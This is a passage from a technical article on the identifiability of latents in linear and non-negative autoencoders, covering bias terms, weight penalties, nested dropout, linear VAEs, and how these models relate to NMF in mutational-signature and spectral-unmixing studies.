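where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_1$ the largest variance. The decoder's columns are then orthogonal and equally long, which leaves only a rotation undetermined. But the units of the latents now depend on the learning rate, which is hardly a property of the data.

### What the bias terms do

With biases, the reconstruction is $W_2W_1x+b$, where $b=W_2b_1+b_2$. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, set the derivative of the loss with respect to $b$ to zero and obtain $b=\bar x-W_2W_1\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the mean of the data. The error for each observation is then

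$$x-\hat x=(x-\bar x)-W_2W_1(x-\bar x).$$

The network therefore fits the centred data even when its inputs are not centred. *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) proves that this centring also occurs with a nonlinear activation in the hidden layer. However, the data determine only $b$. For any $b_1$, some $b_2$ gives the same $b$, so we can add any constant vector to the latents without changing the fit. The latents from two optimal runs therefore agree only up to an affine map.

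Fixing both biases at zero removes the shift, but it also changes what the network fits. It now has to reconstruct the raw data, and it finds the leading eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix

$$\frac1nXX^\top=C+\bar x\bar x^\top,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix. If the mean is far from zero, the second term can easily dominate the first.

Take the four points $(5,2)$, $(5,-2)$, $(6,0)$ and $(4,0)$, whose mean is $(5,0)$, and a linear autoencoder with a single latent.

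| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares along the horizontal axis | 2 | 102 |
| Sum of squares along the vertical axis | 8 | 8 |
| Axis that the latent measures | vertical | horizontal |
| Reconstruction of $(x_1,x_2)$ | $(5,x_2)$ | $(x_1,0)$ |
| Total squared error | 2 | 8 |

With biases, the network stores the mean in $b$ and uses its latent for the direction in which the points differ most. Without biases, only the latent can move the reconstructions away from the origin and toward the points. The two latents are uncorrelated across the four points, although each is optimal for its network. Removing the biases makes the latent more determinate, since it can no longer shift, but also changes what it represents. If the analyst subtracts the mean beforehand, both latents represent the direction in which the points differ most, and fixing the biases at zero does not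 increase the reconstruction error.

In this example, adding a second latent to the bias-free network would recover the vertical axis. In general, if the mean points along an eigenvector of the second-moment matrix, all the other eigenvectors are also eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, with the same eigenvalues. Cadima and Jolliffe proved this in 2009, and *A Bias Trick for Centered Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2019) restates it. The mean of real data rarely lies exactly along an eigenvector, but *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) finds that the first component of uncentred data is often almost parallel to the mean. A network without biases then needs roughly one extra latent. *A Bias Trick* appends the same large number to every observation, so that the first uncentred component absorbs the mean and the later ones approximate the centred components.

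Neither version of the network can detect an anomaly that lies on the fitted line. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that linear autoencoders, with or without biases, reconstruct some anomalous points without error. In the example, the network with biases reconstructs $(5,1000)$ perfectly.

Biases have an additional role in ReLU autoencoders, where they can keep the weighted sums positive and thus in the range where the ReLU is linear. Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, found that such networks came close to the PCA error only with trained biases and with separate weights for the encoder and decoder. Without trained biases, a network with $K$ hidden neurons did about as well as PCA with $K/2$ components, presumably because only half of the neurons were active for a given input. (Requiring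 non-negative weights is another way to keep weighted sums positive if the data are non-negative.)

### Penalties on the weights

From here on, we assume that the data are centred, the biases are zero, and the variances along the principal directions all differ. Several restrictions can then reduce the remaining freedom in $G$.

| Restriction | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| none | any invertible linear map |
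| equal penalties on all weights | rotations and reflections |
| nested dropout | the sign and scale of each latent |
| linear VAE with independent latents in the encoder | the order and signs of the latents |
| a different penalty for each latent | the sign of each latent |

The most common penalty is L2 regularisation, or weight decay, which adds $\lambda(\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2)$ to the loss. To see its effect, take the optimal weights $W_1=GU_k^\top$ and $W_2=U_kG^{-1}$. If $g_1,\dots,g_k$ are the factors by which $G$ stretches space along its main axes, the penalty is

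$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^k\left(g_i^2+\frac1{g_i^2}\right).$$

Each term is smallest at $g_i=1$, when $G$ does not stretch space at all and is therefore a rotation or reflection. The penalty has the same value for all of these, so it can't distinguish between them. Kunin and colleagues prove that the full solution, which also shrinks the weights, is

$$W_2=W_1^\top=U_k(I-\lambda\Sigma_k^{-2})^{1/2}O^\top,$$

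where $O$ is an arbitrary orthogonal matrix and $\Sigma_k^2$ contains the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $XX^\top$. (If an eigenvalue is below $\lambda$, the network ignores its direction.) The form of the penalty matters. A penalty on the product, $\lambda\|W_2W_1\|_F^2$, also shrinks the reconstruction, but it leaves $G$ completely free because it doesn't depend on the individual factors.

This result explained a puzzle raised by *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018). That paper proposed extracting the principal directions from a trained linear autoencoder using the singular value decomposition of its decoder, $W_2=ADB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have orthonormal columns and $D$ is diagonal. Plaut trained a network with 16 latents on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The columns of $W_2$ looked nothing like the principal directions,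 but the columns of $A$ matched them closely, apart from seven reversed signs. Plaut also offered a proof that the method works for any minimiser of the reconstruction error.

Plaut's claim can't be right, because a network with two latents and the decoder $W_2=U_2P\,\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, for any rotation $P$, can reconstruct optimally, but its decomposition gives the rotated directions $U_2P$. Kunin and colleagues read Plaut's code and found that it used weight decay. With this weight penalty, the decoder has the form above, and its decomposition gives $U_k$ because the shrinkage factors $(1-\lambda/\sigma_i^2)^{1/2}$ differ between directions. Plaut withdrew the proof and now presents the statement as a hypothesis. In a test on 10,000 MNIST images with nine latents, Kunin and colleagues recovered the directions from the decoder with the weight penalty, but not with the product penalty or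 no penalty.

Even with the penalty, the network's latents are an unknown rotation of the shrunken principal components. The analyst finds the principal directions by an extra calculation after training.

Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, give each latent its own penalty, with $\lambda_1<\lambda_2<\dots<\lambda_k$, to make the latents themselves principal components. If $\lambda_k$ is below the $k$-th largest variance, the network reaches its minimum loss only when, for every $i$, the $i$-th latent is the $i$-th principal component, up to sign and shrinkage. They also prove that every local minimum is global.

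A latent with penalty $\lambda_j$ that represents a direction of variance $s$ contributes $2\lambda_j-\lambda_j^2/s$ to the minimum loss. If the two variances are 4 and 1 and the penalties are 0.1 and 0.2, the correct order, which pairs the smaller penalty with the larger variance, gives a loss of 0.5575, and the reversed order gives 0.58. The difference of 0.0225 is enough to identify the order in theory, but it is small, and halving the penalties would reduce it to a quarter.

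### Nested dropout

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, order the latents without a weight penalty. At each training step they draw a random number $\ell$ and set every latent after the $\ell$-th to zero. The first latent therefore has to reconstruct the data as well as possible alone, the first two as well as possible together, and so on. This rules out the latents $p_1+p_2$ and $p_2$ from the earlier example, because the first one alone gives an error of 2.25 instead of 1.25.

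In a linear network, the best reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents is the projection of the data onto the first $\ell$ principal directions. Subtracting the projection onto the first $\ell-1$ directions leaves only the component along the $\ell$-th, so the $\ell$-th latent must be a multiple of the $\ell$-th principal component. Rippel and colleagues also constrain the weight vectors to be orthonormal, which fixes the scale and leaves only the signs undetermined. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) adapts the same loss to sparse autoencoders.

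### Linear variational autoencoders

A linear VAE removes the rotation in a less obvious way. Its decoder is the probabilistic PCA model, $x=W_2z+\mu+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every measurement. The most likely decoder is

$$W_2=U_k(\Lambda_k-\sigma^2I)^{1/2}R,$$

where $\Lambda_k$ contains the $k$ largest variances and $R$ is a rotation that the likelihood cannot determine, as in factor analysis.

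A VAE, however, maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the ELBO. The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's approximate posterior and the true one. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies the usual encoder, which treats the latents as independent given the input. The true posterior has this form only if the decoder's columns are orthogonal. Among the decoders that maximise the likelihood, only those whose columns are the scaled principal directions meet this condition.

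Suppose the two largest variances are 5 and 2 and the noise variance is 1. With $R=I$, the posterior covariance of the latents is diagonal, with entries 0.2 and 0.5. If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees, the likelihood stays the same, but the posterior covariance becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.35&0.15\\0.15&0.35\end{pmatrix}$$

(or the same with negative off-diagonal entries). An encoder with independent latents can't represent the covariance of 0.15, so the ELBO drops by about 0.10 per observation. The restriction on the encoder's distribution therefore identifies the latents, though modellers usually adopt it for convenience.

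Lucas and colleagues also prove that the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the likelihood. If the decoder's columns are not orthogonal, a small rotation towards orthogonality improves the encoder's fit without changing the likelihood. But the likelihood can itself have poor local maxima. If the modeller fixes the noise variance above the variance of some direction, the noise term accounts for that direction, and a latent collapses. This resembles the L2 result, where the network discards directions with eigenvalues below $\lambda$. Bao and colleagues connect linear VAEs to penalties more closely, by showing that once the encoder is optimal, training the decoder is equivalent to penalising each latent's weights differently, with the lightest penalties on the latents with the longest decoder columns.

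### Slow convergence

These theorems describe the optimum, but training can take a very long time to reach it. Bao and colleagues observed two stages of training. The network found the principal subspace quickly, because a wrong subspace increases the reconstruction error. It then rotated towards the principal directions very slowly, because rotation barely changes the loss. The second stage is therefore hard to notice from the training or validation loss alone.

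The condition number measures this difficulty. It is the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature of the loss at the optimum. The steepest direction limits the size of a stable step, so progress along the flattest one takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the ratio. For nested dropout, with the random draws replaced by their average, Bao and colleagues prove that the condition number is at least

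$$\frac{8\sigma_1^2(k-1)^2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_k^2},$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the largest and the $k$-th largest variance. That is more than 2,800 for 20 latents and more than 300,000 for 200. Even this assumes that the analyst chose the dropout probabilities optimally, which requires knowing the variances in advance. Their bound for unequal penalties also grows with the number of latents, at a rate that depends on the variances.

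They measured the distance from alignment as one minus the average squared cosine between each principal direction and the closest decoder column. On MNIST with 20 latents, equal penalties never aligned the latents, as the theory predicts. Unequal penalties aligned them slowly under gradient descent with momentum, and faster with the Adam optimiser. They then varied the number of latents from 2 to 500 on 5,000 synthetic observations with 1,000 measurements each, and counted the passes through the data (epochs) needed to reach a distance of 0.3. This target is lenient, since it can be met with every column 33 degrees away from its direction. With many latents, both unequal penalties and the averaged nested dropout failed to reach it within 50,000 epochs, even with Adam.

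Bao and colleagues also propose a remedy, the rotation augmented gradient, which adds a small rotation to every training step to reduce the correlations between latents without affecting the reconstruction. In their experiments this aligned the latents much faster than either regulariser did with momentum, but it changes the training rule, not the loss.

This is not a serious practical problem for a linear autoencoder, because we can run ordinary PCA on the reconstructions from the $k$ latents after training and obtain the directions almost immediately. It matters more for nonlinear networks, which often have no such shortcut. A theorem that identifies the latents at the optimum may be of little use for a network whose loss has merely stopped falling.

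### Equal variances

A linear autoencoder uses only the covariance matrix of centred data, so even unequal penalties can't separate principal directions with equal variances. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA while test loss misaligns with generalization* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the data contain a hidden direction that is not among the leading eigenvectors. A linear autoencoder's weights overlap with this direction no more than random weights would, while nonlinear autoencoders can find it.

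Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, use the shape of the distribution to separate directions with equal variances. For example, points spread evenly over a square have the same variance in every direction, but their coordinates are independent only when the axes are parallel to the sides, so an independence criterion can find those axes.

Earlier versions of "nonlinear PCA" added a nonlinear function to a linear autoencoder to exploit this, but they needed whitened data. Whitening gives every component a variance of one, so it discards the order of the components and the information about which ones to drop. Kanavati and colleagues put the standard deviations inside the network instead. Treating each observation $x$ as a row vector, they minimise

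$$E\left\|x-h(xW\Sigma^{-1})\Sigma W^\top\right\|^2,$$

where $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with the latents' standard deviations and $h$ is a function such as a scaled tanh. They also update $W$ only through its role in the encoder, because the decoder's contribution to the gradient would otherwise overwhelm the part that separates the components. The latents keep their order by variance, and those with equal variances become identifiable if they are independent and non-Gaussian.

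This still requires the true directions to be orthogonal. Otherwise the method needs a second rotation, as in full ICA. The convergence guarantee is also only local, although simulations of related ICA losses tend to reach the global solution.

### Ordered latents in nonlinear autoencoders

Ordering the latents is harder in a nonlinear autoencoder, because the encoder can shrink a latent to avoid a penalty on its variance and the decoder can enlarge it again. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PCAE*, try to prevent this by also requiring the encoder to preserve distances. For each pair of observations, the distance between their latent vectors should equal the distance between the observations along the surface on which the data lie. Their principal component autoencoder minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of

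$$\sum_i\gamma_i\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i)+E\left|\,\|z-z'\|^2-d(x,x')^2\right|,\qquad 0<\gamma_1<\gamma_2<\dots<2,$$

where $d$ is the distance along the surface. The increasing weights $\gamma_i$ make it cheapest to put the most variance into the first latent. The upper limit of 2 stops the network from shrinking the latents. The average squared distance between two random points is twice their total variance, so shrinking a latent loses more in the second term than it gains in the first.

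If the encoder preserves all distances exactly, its latents can differ between runs only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. The variance term then selects the principal axes, as in ordinary PCA on a flattened version of the data. But some surfaces, such as a sphere, cannot be flattened without distorting distances. On such data, training has to trade off the two terms and the reconstruction error against one another.

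Zhan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of synthetic images, dSprites and 3DShapes, which vary in four and five ways, respectively, once the object's shape is fixed. They gave each network 16 latents and counted how many it needed to account for 99% of the variance or, for the other autoencoders, 99% of a similar relevance score.

| Method | dSprites (true number 4) | 3DShapes (true number 5) |
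|---|---|---|
| Principal component autoencoder | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| The same without the distance term | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| The same without the variance term | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder, similar to nested dropout | 7.4 | 6.2 |

The full method gave the correct number of latents in every run, and both of its terms were necessary. On MNIST, where the true number is unknown, it needed 11 latents, which agrees with a standard estimate of 11 to 13. With 64 latents, an epoch took about 9 seconds, compared with 204 for the hierarchical autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the data separately from each set of leading latents.

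These experiments show that the method can find the number of latents needed to represent the data. They are weaker evidence about what each latent represents, since a rotation of the four true factors in dSprites would also have four dimensions. The variance term selects among such rotations by variance, but an object's position, size and orientation need not be the directions of greatest variance.

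## Non-negative autoencoders without biases

An L2 penalty leaves the latents of a linear autoencoder free to rotate. Forbidding negative weights rules out most of these rotations, because rotating a set of non-negative numbers usually makes some of them negative. This constraint also suits data in which causes add up and never cancel, such as the mutations in a tumour. Tobacco smoke, ultraviolet light and other causes each leave a characteristic pattern of mutations, called a mutational signature, and a tumour accumulates mutations from several causes. Geneticists usually extract signatures with NMF, but some have switched to autoencoders with non-negative weights and interpret the results in the same way. *On the Relation Between Autoencoders and Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Egendal, Brøndum and colleagues, 2024) works out when the two methods are comparable.

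### From an autoencoder to convex NMF

Let $V$ be a table of mutation counts with one row for each of $M$ mutation types and one column for each of $N$ patients. NMF approximates it as $V\approx HW$. Each of the $K$ columns of $H$ is a signature, and $W$ contains the exposures, which are the numbers of mutations that each signature contributes to each patient. An autoencoder with one hidden layer, applied to the rows of the same table, computes

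$$\hat V=\phi_{\text{dec}}\bigl(\phi_{\text{enc}}(VW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}})\,W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}\bigr).$$

Setting both biases to zero and both activations to the identity gives $\hat V=VW_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$, the linear autoencoder whose optimum is the principal subspace. If we also require $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ to be non-negative, this becomes the formula for convex NMF, which Ding, Li and Jordan introduced in 2010. The signatures are $H=VW_{\text{enc}}$ and the exposures are $W=W_{\text{dec}}$.

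Convex NMF is a restricted form of NMF. Ordinary NMF allows any non-negative signature, but here each signature has to be a weighted sum of the patients' own mutation profiles. (We can divide the weights by their total and enlarge the exposures to compensate, which makes the sum a weighted average, or convex combination.)

The zero biases matter for this equivalence. An encoder bias would add the same constant to a signature's weight on every mutation type, and a decoder bias would give a patient the same number of extra mutations of every type. Replacing the identity activation with a ReLU would change nothing when the data and weights are non-negative and there are no biases. But a ReLU cannot replace the restriction on the weights, because if the encoder's weights can be negative, the signatures no longer have to be averages of patients, even though the ReLU keeps them non-negative.

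### Which way round the table goes

Neural networks normally take one observation at a time, which here would be one patient. Egendal and colleagues do the opposite, which changes what the latents are.

| | One mutation type per input | One patient per input |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | the signatures' weights on that mutation type | the patient's exposures |
| Decoder weights | exposures | signatures |
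| Restriction from a non-negative linear encoder | signatures are sums of patients' profiles | exposures are sums of mutation counts |
| New patient | needs a new fit | can go through the trained encoder |

The algebra works in both cases, since the second is convex NMF of the transposed table, but the restriction in the second column is easier to justify. An average of real patients is at least a plausible mutation profile for a signature. There is less reason to require a patient's tobacco exposure to be a non-negatively weighted sum of mutation counts, because a mutation type that is common in other signatures might be evidence against tobacco exposure.

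The drawback is that the network has separate weights for every patient. With 418 patients, four signatures and the standard 96 mutation types, it has 3,344 weights, compared with 2,056 for NMF. Yet NMF can represent every reconstruction that the network can, so the network's lowest possible error is never below that of NMF.

### Tests on simulated and real genomes

Egendal and colleagues first simulated 30 patients from two signatures over six mutation types,

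$$h_1=\tfrac16(2,2,1,1,0,0),\qquad h_2=\tfrac13(0,0,0,1,1,1).$$

Ten patients had on average 180 mutations from the first signature and 20 from the second, ten had 100 from each, and ten had 20 from the first and 180 from the second. The reconstruction error was 12.95 for NMF, 13.00 for convex NMF with its original update rule, and 13.64 for the autoencoder. Egendal and colleagues describe the factors from convex NMF and the autoencoder as identical, but then their errors would be equal. The difference must come from the optimisation, since both methods minimise the same loss and started from the same weights.

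The restriction also prevents exact recovery here, because even the purest patients get a tenth of their mutations from the other signature. If the first signature is estimated as an average of patients, each of the last two mutation types will therefore make up at least 3.3% of it, apart from noise, when the true value is zero.

They then compared NMF and the autoencoder on tumours from the Genomics England 100,000 Genomes Project. For each of three cancers, they divided the patients 30 times into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%). They measured how consistent the signatures were by matching those from each pair of training sets and averaging the cosine similarities of the matches. Cosine similarity is 1 for proportional signatures and 0 for signatures with no mutation type in common.

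| Cancer | Patients | Signatures | Autoencoder's error relative to NMF, training | Same, test | Consistency, NMF | Consistency, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovary | 523 | 4 | 2.17 | 1.63 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Prostate | 311 | 5 | 2.24 | 1.23 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Uterus | 713 | 8 | 2.61 | 2.45 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The higher training error is expected. The test error is more informative because Egendal and colleagues kept the signatures fixed and fitted the test patients' exposures the same way for both methods. The autoencoder's signatures did worse on new patients, though they should have done better if the restriction had prevented overfitting. Convex NMF with its original update rule had errors similar to the autoencoder's, so the restriction probably explains most of the gap.

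The signatures were more alike than the errors. The autoencoder's signatures matched entries in COSMIC, the leading library of known signatures, with average similarities of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.83 for the three cancers. Egendal and colleagues report 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90 for NMF. However, the four individual similarities they list for NMF on ovarian cancer average 0.86, not 0.80, which would put NMF ahead on all three cancers. The comparison favours NMF because most COSMIC entries come from NMF. Signatures can also differ in interpretation even when the average similarities are close. One NMF signature for ovarian cancer matched SBS3 at 0.95, but the autoencoder's counterpart was closest to SBS40a, at 0.80.

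The two versions of convex NMF are mathematically equivalent, but they produced different signatures on the real data, with average similarities of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.91. On prostate cancer, convex NMF was closer to ordinary NMF (0.95) than to the autoencoder.

The journal version, *On the Relation Between Linear Autoencoders and Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025), adds the word "linear" to the title and claims equivalence only for this design. It still concludes that the autoencoder does not improve on NMF for extracting signatures.

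### When non-negative factors are unique

Non-negativity alone does not make the factors unique, and a table of three mutation types (rows) and three patients (columns) shows how different they can be:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1\\1&2&3\\4&4&4\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1\\1&2&3\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0\\0&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

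In the first factorisation, each signature lacks one mutation type and every patient has both signatures. In the second, both signatures contain all three types, and the first and third patients each have only one signature. Infinitely many factorisations lie between these two, and ordinary NMF has no criterion for choosing among them.

Convex NMF allows only the second factorisation. Its signatures have to be averages of patients, and the patients have to be sums of signatures, so the two signatures can only be the two most extreme patients. The same argument works whenever $K$ equals the rank of the table and the fit is exact, so all optimal networks then have the same latents, up to order and scale. But if the first factorisation describes how the mutations arose, these latents are wrong, so they are statistically identifiable without being structurally identifiable. Cosine similarity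 would barely reveal the error, since it is 0.97 between the wrong signature $(3,1,4)$ and the true signature $(1,0,1)$.

With real data the fit is never exact, and convex NMF can then be ambiguous too. Suppose three patients each have a single mutation, each of a different type, and we fit two signatures. One optimal network reproduces the first two patients and outputs zero for the third, while another reproduces the last two and outputs zero for the first. A third reproduces the first patient and reconstructs the other two with a shared signature, half of one type and half of the other. All three have a total squared error of 1, the minimum for a network with two latents.

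The factorisation is unique, up to the order and scale of the signatures, if every signature has an anchor mutation type that occurs in no other signature and a pure patient who has no other signature. Any two exact factorisations $HW$ and $H'W'$ of a table of rank $K$ are related by an invertible matrix $G$, with $H'=HG$ and $W'=G^{-1}W$. An anchor's row of $H$ has only one positive entry, so the same row of $HG$ is a positive multiple of a row of $G$. Since $HG$ is non-negative and every signature has an anchor, $G$ can't have negative entries. By the same reasoning, the pure patients ensure that $G^{-1}$ can't have negative entries either. A non-negative matrix with a non-negative inverse can only reorder and rescale the signatures.

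Both halves of this argument are necessary in the example. The first factorisation has anchor types but no pure patients, and the second has pure patients but no anchor types. If we add the patients $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ to the table, only the first factorisation remains valid. Researchers call data separable when one of the two conditions holds, usually the one about pure observations. Separability alone is enough for an algorithm that looks for signatures among the observations, but not for ordinary NMF.

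A weaker condition allows every patient to be a mixture. The exposures are sufficiently scattered if the non-negative combinations of the columns of $W$ include every vector $w$ with

$$\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\ \ge\ \sqrt{K-1}\,\|w\|,$$

together with a technical requirement that excludes borderline cases. If the exposures and the rows of $H$ are both sufficiently scattered, the factorisation is unique. With three signatures, we can plot each patient's shares as a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure patients. The region that the points span then has to contain the largest circle that fits in the triangle. Patients who have two of the three signatures in a ratio of 3 to 1, in all six arrangements, satisfy this, although none of them is pure. At 2 to 1 they would not quite satisfy it. With two signatures, the condition is no weaker than requiring pure patients.

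We can rarely check either condition on real tumours without already knowing the signatures. *Accurate and sensitive mutational signature analysis with MuSiCal* describes a simulation with four real signatures in which NMF recovered three accurately but distorted SBS3, which is spread more evenly over the mutation types. The estimate of SBS3 had too little weight on the types common in the other three signatures, and an analyst could mistake it for a new signature.

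MuSiCal's remedy is minimum-volume NMF, which favours signatures that enclose the data as tightly as possible. In the table above, this method would select the second factorisation. The method therefore recovers the true signatures only if the patients are scattered widely enough.

Adding a bias can also make the latents more determinate, although the match with convex NMF requires zero biases. Laurberg and Hansen (2007), in *On affine non-negative matrix factorization*, add a constant offset to the NMF model, similar to a decoder bias, and find that it improves uniqueness and the accuracy of the factors. In the small table, subtracting an offset of $(1,1,4)$ from every patient leaves $(2,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$, which has a unique factorisation with two signatures of one mutation type each.

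### Latent budget analysis

Social scientists have used a similar model since the 1980s for tables of proportions. Suppose the rows are continents, the columns are ways of paying, and each row gives the proportions of people on that continent who use cash, cards, mobile apps and cheques. Latent budget analysis explains each row as a mixture of $K$ typical profiles, or latent budgets. If $\alpha_{k|i}$ is the share of budget $k$ on continent $i$ and $\beta_{j|k}$ is the proportion of payment method $j$ in budget $k$, the model is

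$$\pi_{j|i}=\sum_{k=1}^K\alpha_{k|i}\,\beta_{j|k},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_{k|i}=\sum_j\beta_{j|k}=1,$$

with no negative values. With two budgets, one might contain mostly modern methods and the other mostly old-fashioned ones.

Roberta Siciliano and Ab Mooijaart turned latent budget analysis into a neural network in 2001. *Neural Networks for Latent Budget Analysis of Compositional Data* (Yang, Bagheri and van der Heijden, 2021) writes the network as $Y=XAB^\top+E$, with identity activations and both biases fixed at zero. Each row of $X$ represents one person, with a 1 for their continent and zeros elsewhere, and $Y$ records their payment method in the same way. The encoder weights $A$ are the mixing shares $\alpha$, the decoder weights $B$ are the budgets $\beta$, and $E$ is the error.

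The input only selects a continent, so the latents are that continent's row of $A$. They don't have to be combinations of the data, so this network corresponds to ordinary NMF of the table of proportions, not to convex NMF. In *Probabilistic Latent Variable Models as Nonnegative Factorizations*, Shashanka, Raj and Smaragdis (2008) found a similar link for models fitted by maximum likelihood, where a latent class model of the same form has the same update rule as one version of NMF.

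Making the weights sum to one fixes the scale of the latents but doesn't stop them from mixing. If we divide each patient's counts in the earlier example by 8 to get proportions, both factorisations are still valid, with different conditional probabilities as their weights.

Yang and colleagues wanted better predictions, so they removed the constraints on the weights, added biases and allowed more hidden units. They compared the two networks on simulated data with four classes and on a public data set in which five binary features indicate one of ten LED display patterns.

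| | Hidden units | Accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, constrained | 3 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Simulated data, relaxed | 8 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| LED data, constrained | 8 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| LED data, relaxed | 128 | 0.73 | 0.06 |

The constrained network never predicted one of the four simulated classes or two of the ten LED classes. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints, because the relaxed networks also had more hidden units. On the LED data both layers were linear, so 128 hidden units can represent no more than 10 could. The constrained network's error on that data set also looks like an artefact. Five inputs are active at a time and each contributes outputs that sum to one, so the outputs sum to five. (Predicting zero for every class would have an error of only 0.10.)

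The relaxed model predicts better, but its latents are no longer meaningful, because many pairs of weight matrices give the same predictions. Yang and colleagues therefore multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output and interpret the sum of these products over all paths. In a linear network, this sum is an entry of $AB^\top$. The interpretation is stable, but it describes how the inputs relate to the outputs, not what any latent represents. Grouping the outputs by these sums gives clusters that partly resemble the latent budgets, but each output belongs to only one cluster, whereas budgets can overlap.

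In *Simultaneous Latent Budget Trees for Stratified Classification*, Buoncompagni, Pellegrino and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to decision trees for data divided into groups, such as men and women with the nerve disease ALS. At each branch, they fit a network with two latent budgets to each group, either separately or with some weights shared between groups. The constant term is still zero, and a softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. Patients in category $i$ go to the first child node if $\alpha_{1|i}\ge0.5$ and to the second otherwise.

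The remaining ambiguity can affect such a split. If we treat the three patients in the earlier table as three categories in one group, the first factorisation gives them shares of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 of the first budget. Replacing only the second budget with the third category's profile keeps the fit exact but changes these shares to 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so the middle category moves to the other child node.

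### Freeing the encoder

Several researchers keep the non-negative linear decoder without biases but allow the encoder to be any network that takes one observation as input. If the encoder is flexible enough to find the best non-negative latents for every observation, the autoencoder can reach the same minimum error as ordinary NMF. It doesn't have the extra restriction of convex NMF, but its solutions are as ambiguous as those of ordinary NMF.

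In *Investigating Nonnegative Autoencoders for Efficient Audio Decomposition*, Özer, Hansen and colleagues decompose piano recordings into notes, using a linear encoder with unrestricted weights followed by a ReLU. On eight recordings, the network's error was 3% to 9% higher than that of NMF when trained with RMSprop, but up to three times as high as that of NMF when trained with plain gradient descent. They report that the RMSprop network learned sounds similar to those of NMF. But they also used the musical score to rule out notes when they should not sound, and frequencies that a note should not contain. These known zeros tie each latent to one note and remove much of the freedom to mix.

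In chemistry, the corresponding task is spectral unmixing. A Raman spectrum records how a sample scatters laser light, and the spectrum of a mixture is roughly the sum of its components' spectra, weighted by their proportions. *Hyperspectral unmixing for Raman spectroscopy via physics-constrained autoencoders* (Georgiev, Fernández-Galiana et al., 2024) uses autoencoders whose decoder weights represent the component spectra and whose latents represent the proportions. It compares four encoders, ranging from two ordinary layers to a transformer, against N-FINDR and vertex component analysis, two older methods that look for pure spectra among the measurements.

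They prepared 240 mixtures of four sugars in water, with known concentrations. When the data included measurements of the pure solutions, the older methods did about as well as the autoencoders on clean spectra. Without those measurements, the autoencoders recovered the component spectra and proportions much more accurately. Leaving them out in effect tests what happens when separability fails. None of the sugar solutions made up more than 32% of any mixture, but many mixtures lacked one or more sugars entirely, which is the kind of spread that helps satisfy the scattering condition. The older methods were unlikely to do well without pure spectra, so a comparison with NMF would have shown more clearly whether the flexible encoder itself helps.

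In *VAE-MS*, Egendal, Brøndum and colleagues (2026) extract mutational signatures with a deep encoder and random latents that follow a Poisson distribution, which suits counts. They compared their method with two forms of NMF and with MUSE-XAE (Pancotti et al.), an autoencoder that also has a nonlinear encoder but adds a minimum-volume penalty. One test used 2,700 simulated tumours with 21 known signatures. The table gives average cosine similarities when every method had to extract 21 signatures.

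| Method | Type | Similarity to the true signatures | Similarity between data splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-MS | variational autoencoder | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| MUSE-XAE | autoencoder with minimum-volume penalty | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| SigneR | Bayesian NMF | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| SigProfilerExtractor | NMF | 0.94 | 0.81 |

VAE-MS's signatures were the most consistent but the least accurate. Part of the consistency may come from its prior, which Egendal and colleagues set using an NMF solution. The signatures also formed poorly separated clusters across the splits, possibly because some of the 21 were near-duplicates. When the number of signatures was not fixed, VAE-MS selected only 13 to 18.

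Egendal and colleagues attribute the poor match to the simulation, which multiplied signatures by exposures and so favoured linear methods. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the decoder of VAE-MS has the same linear form, and MUSE-XAE did well on the same data with a nonlinear encoder. The minimum-volume penalty may explain why the two autoencoders performed differently, but they differ in too many other ways to be sure. The uncertainty estimates of VAE-MS were also unreliable, as its 95% intervals contained the true exposures only about 24% of the time, and about 8% in an easier simulation with three signatures.

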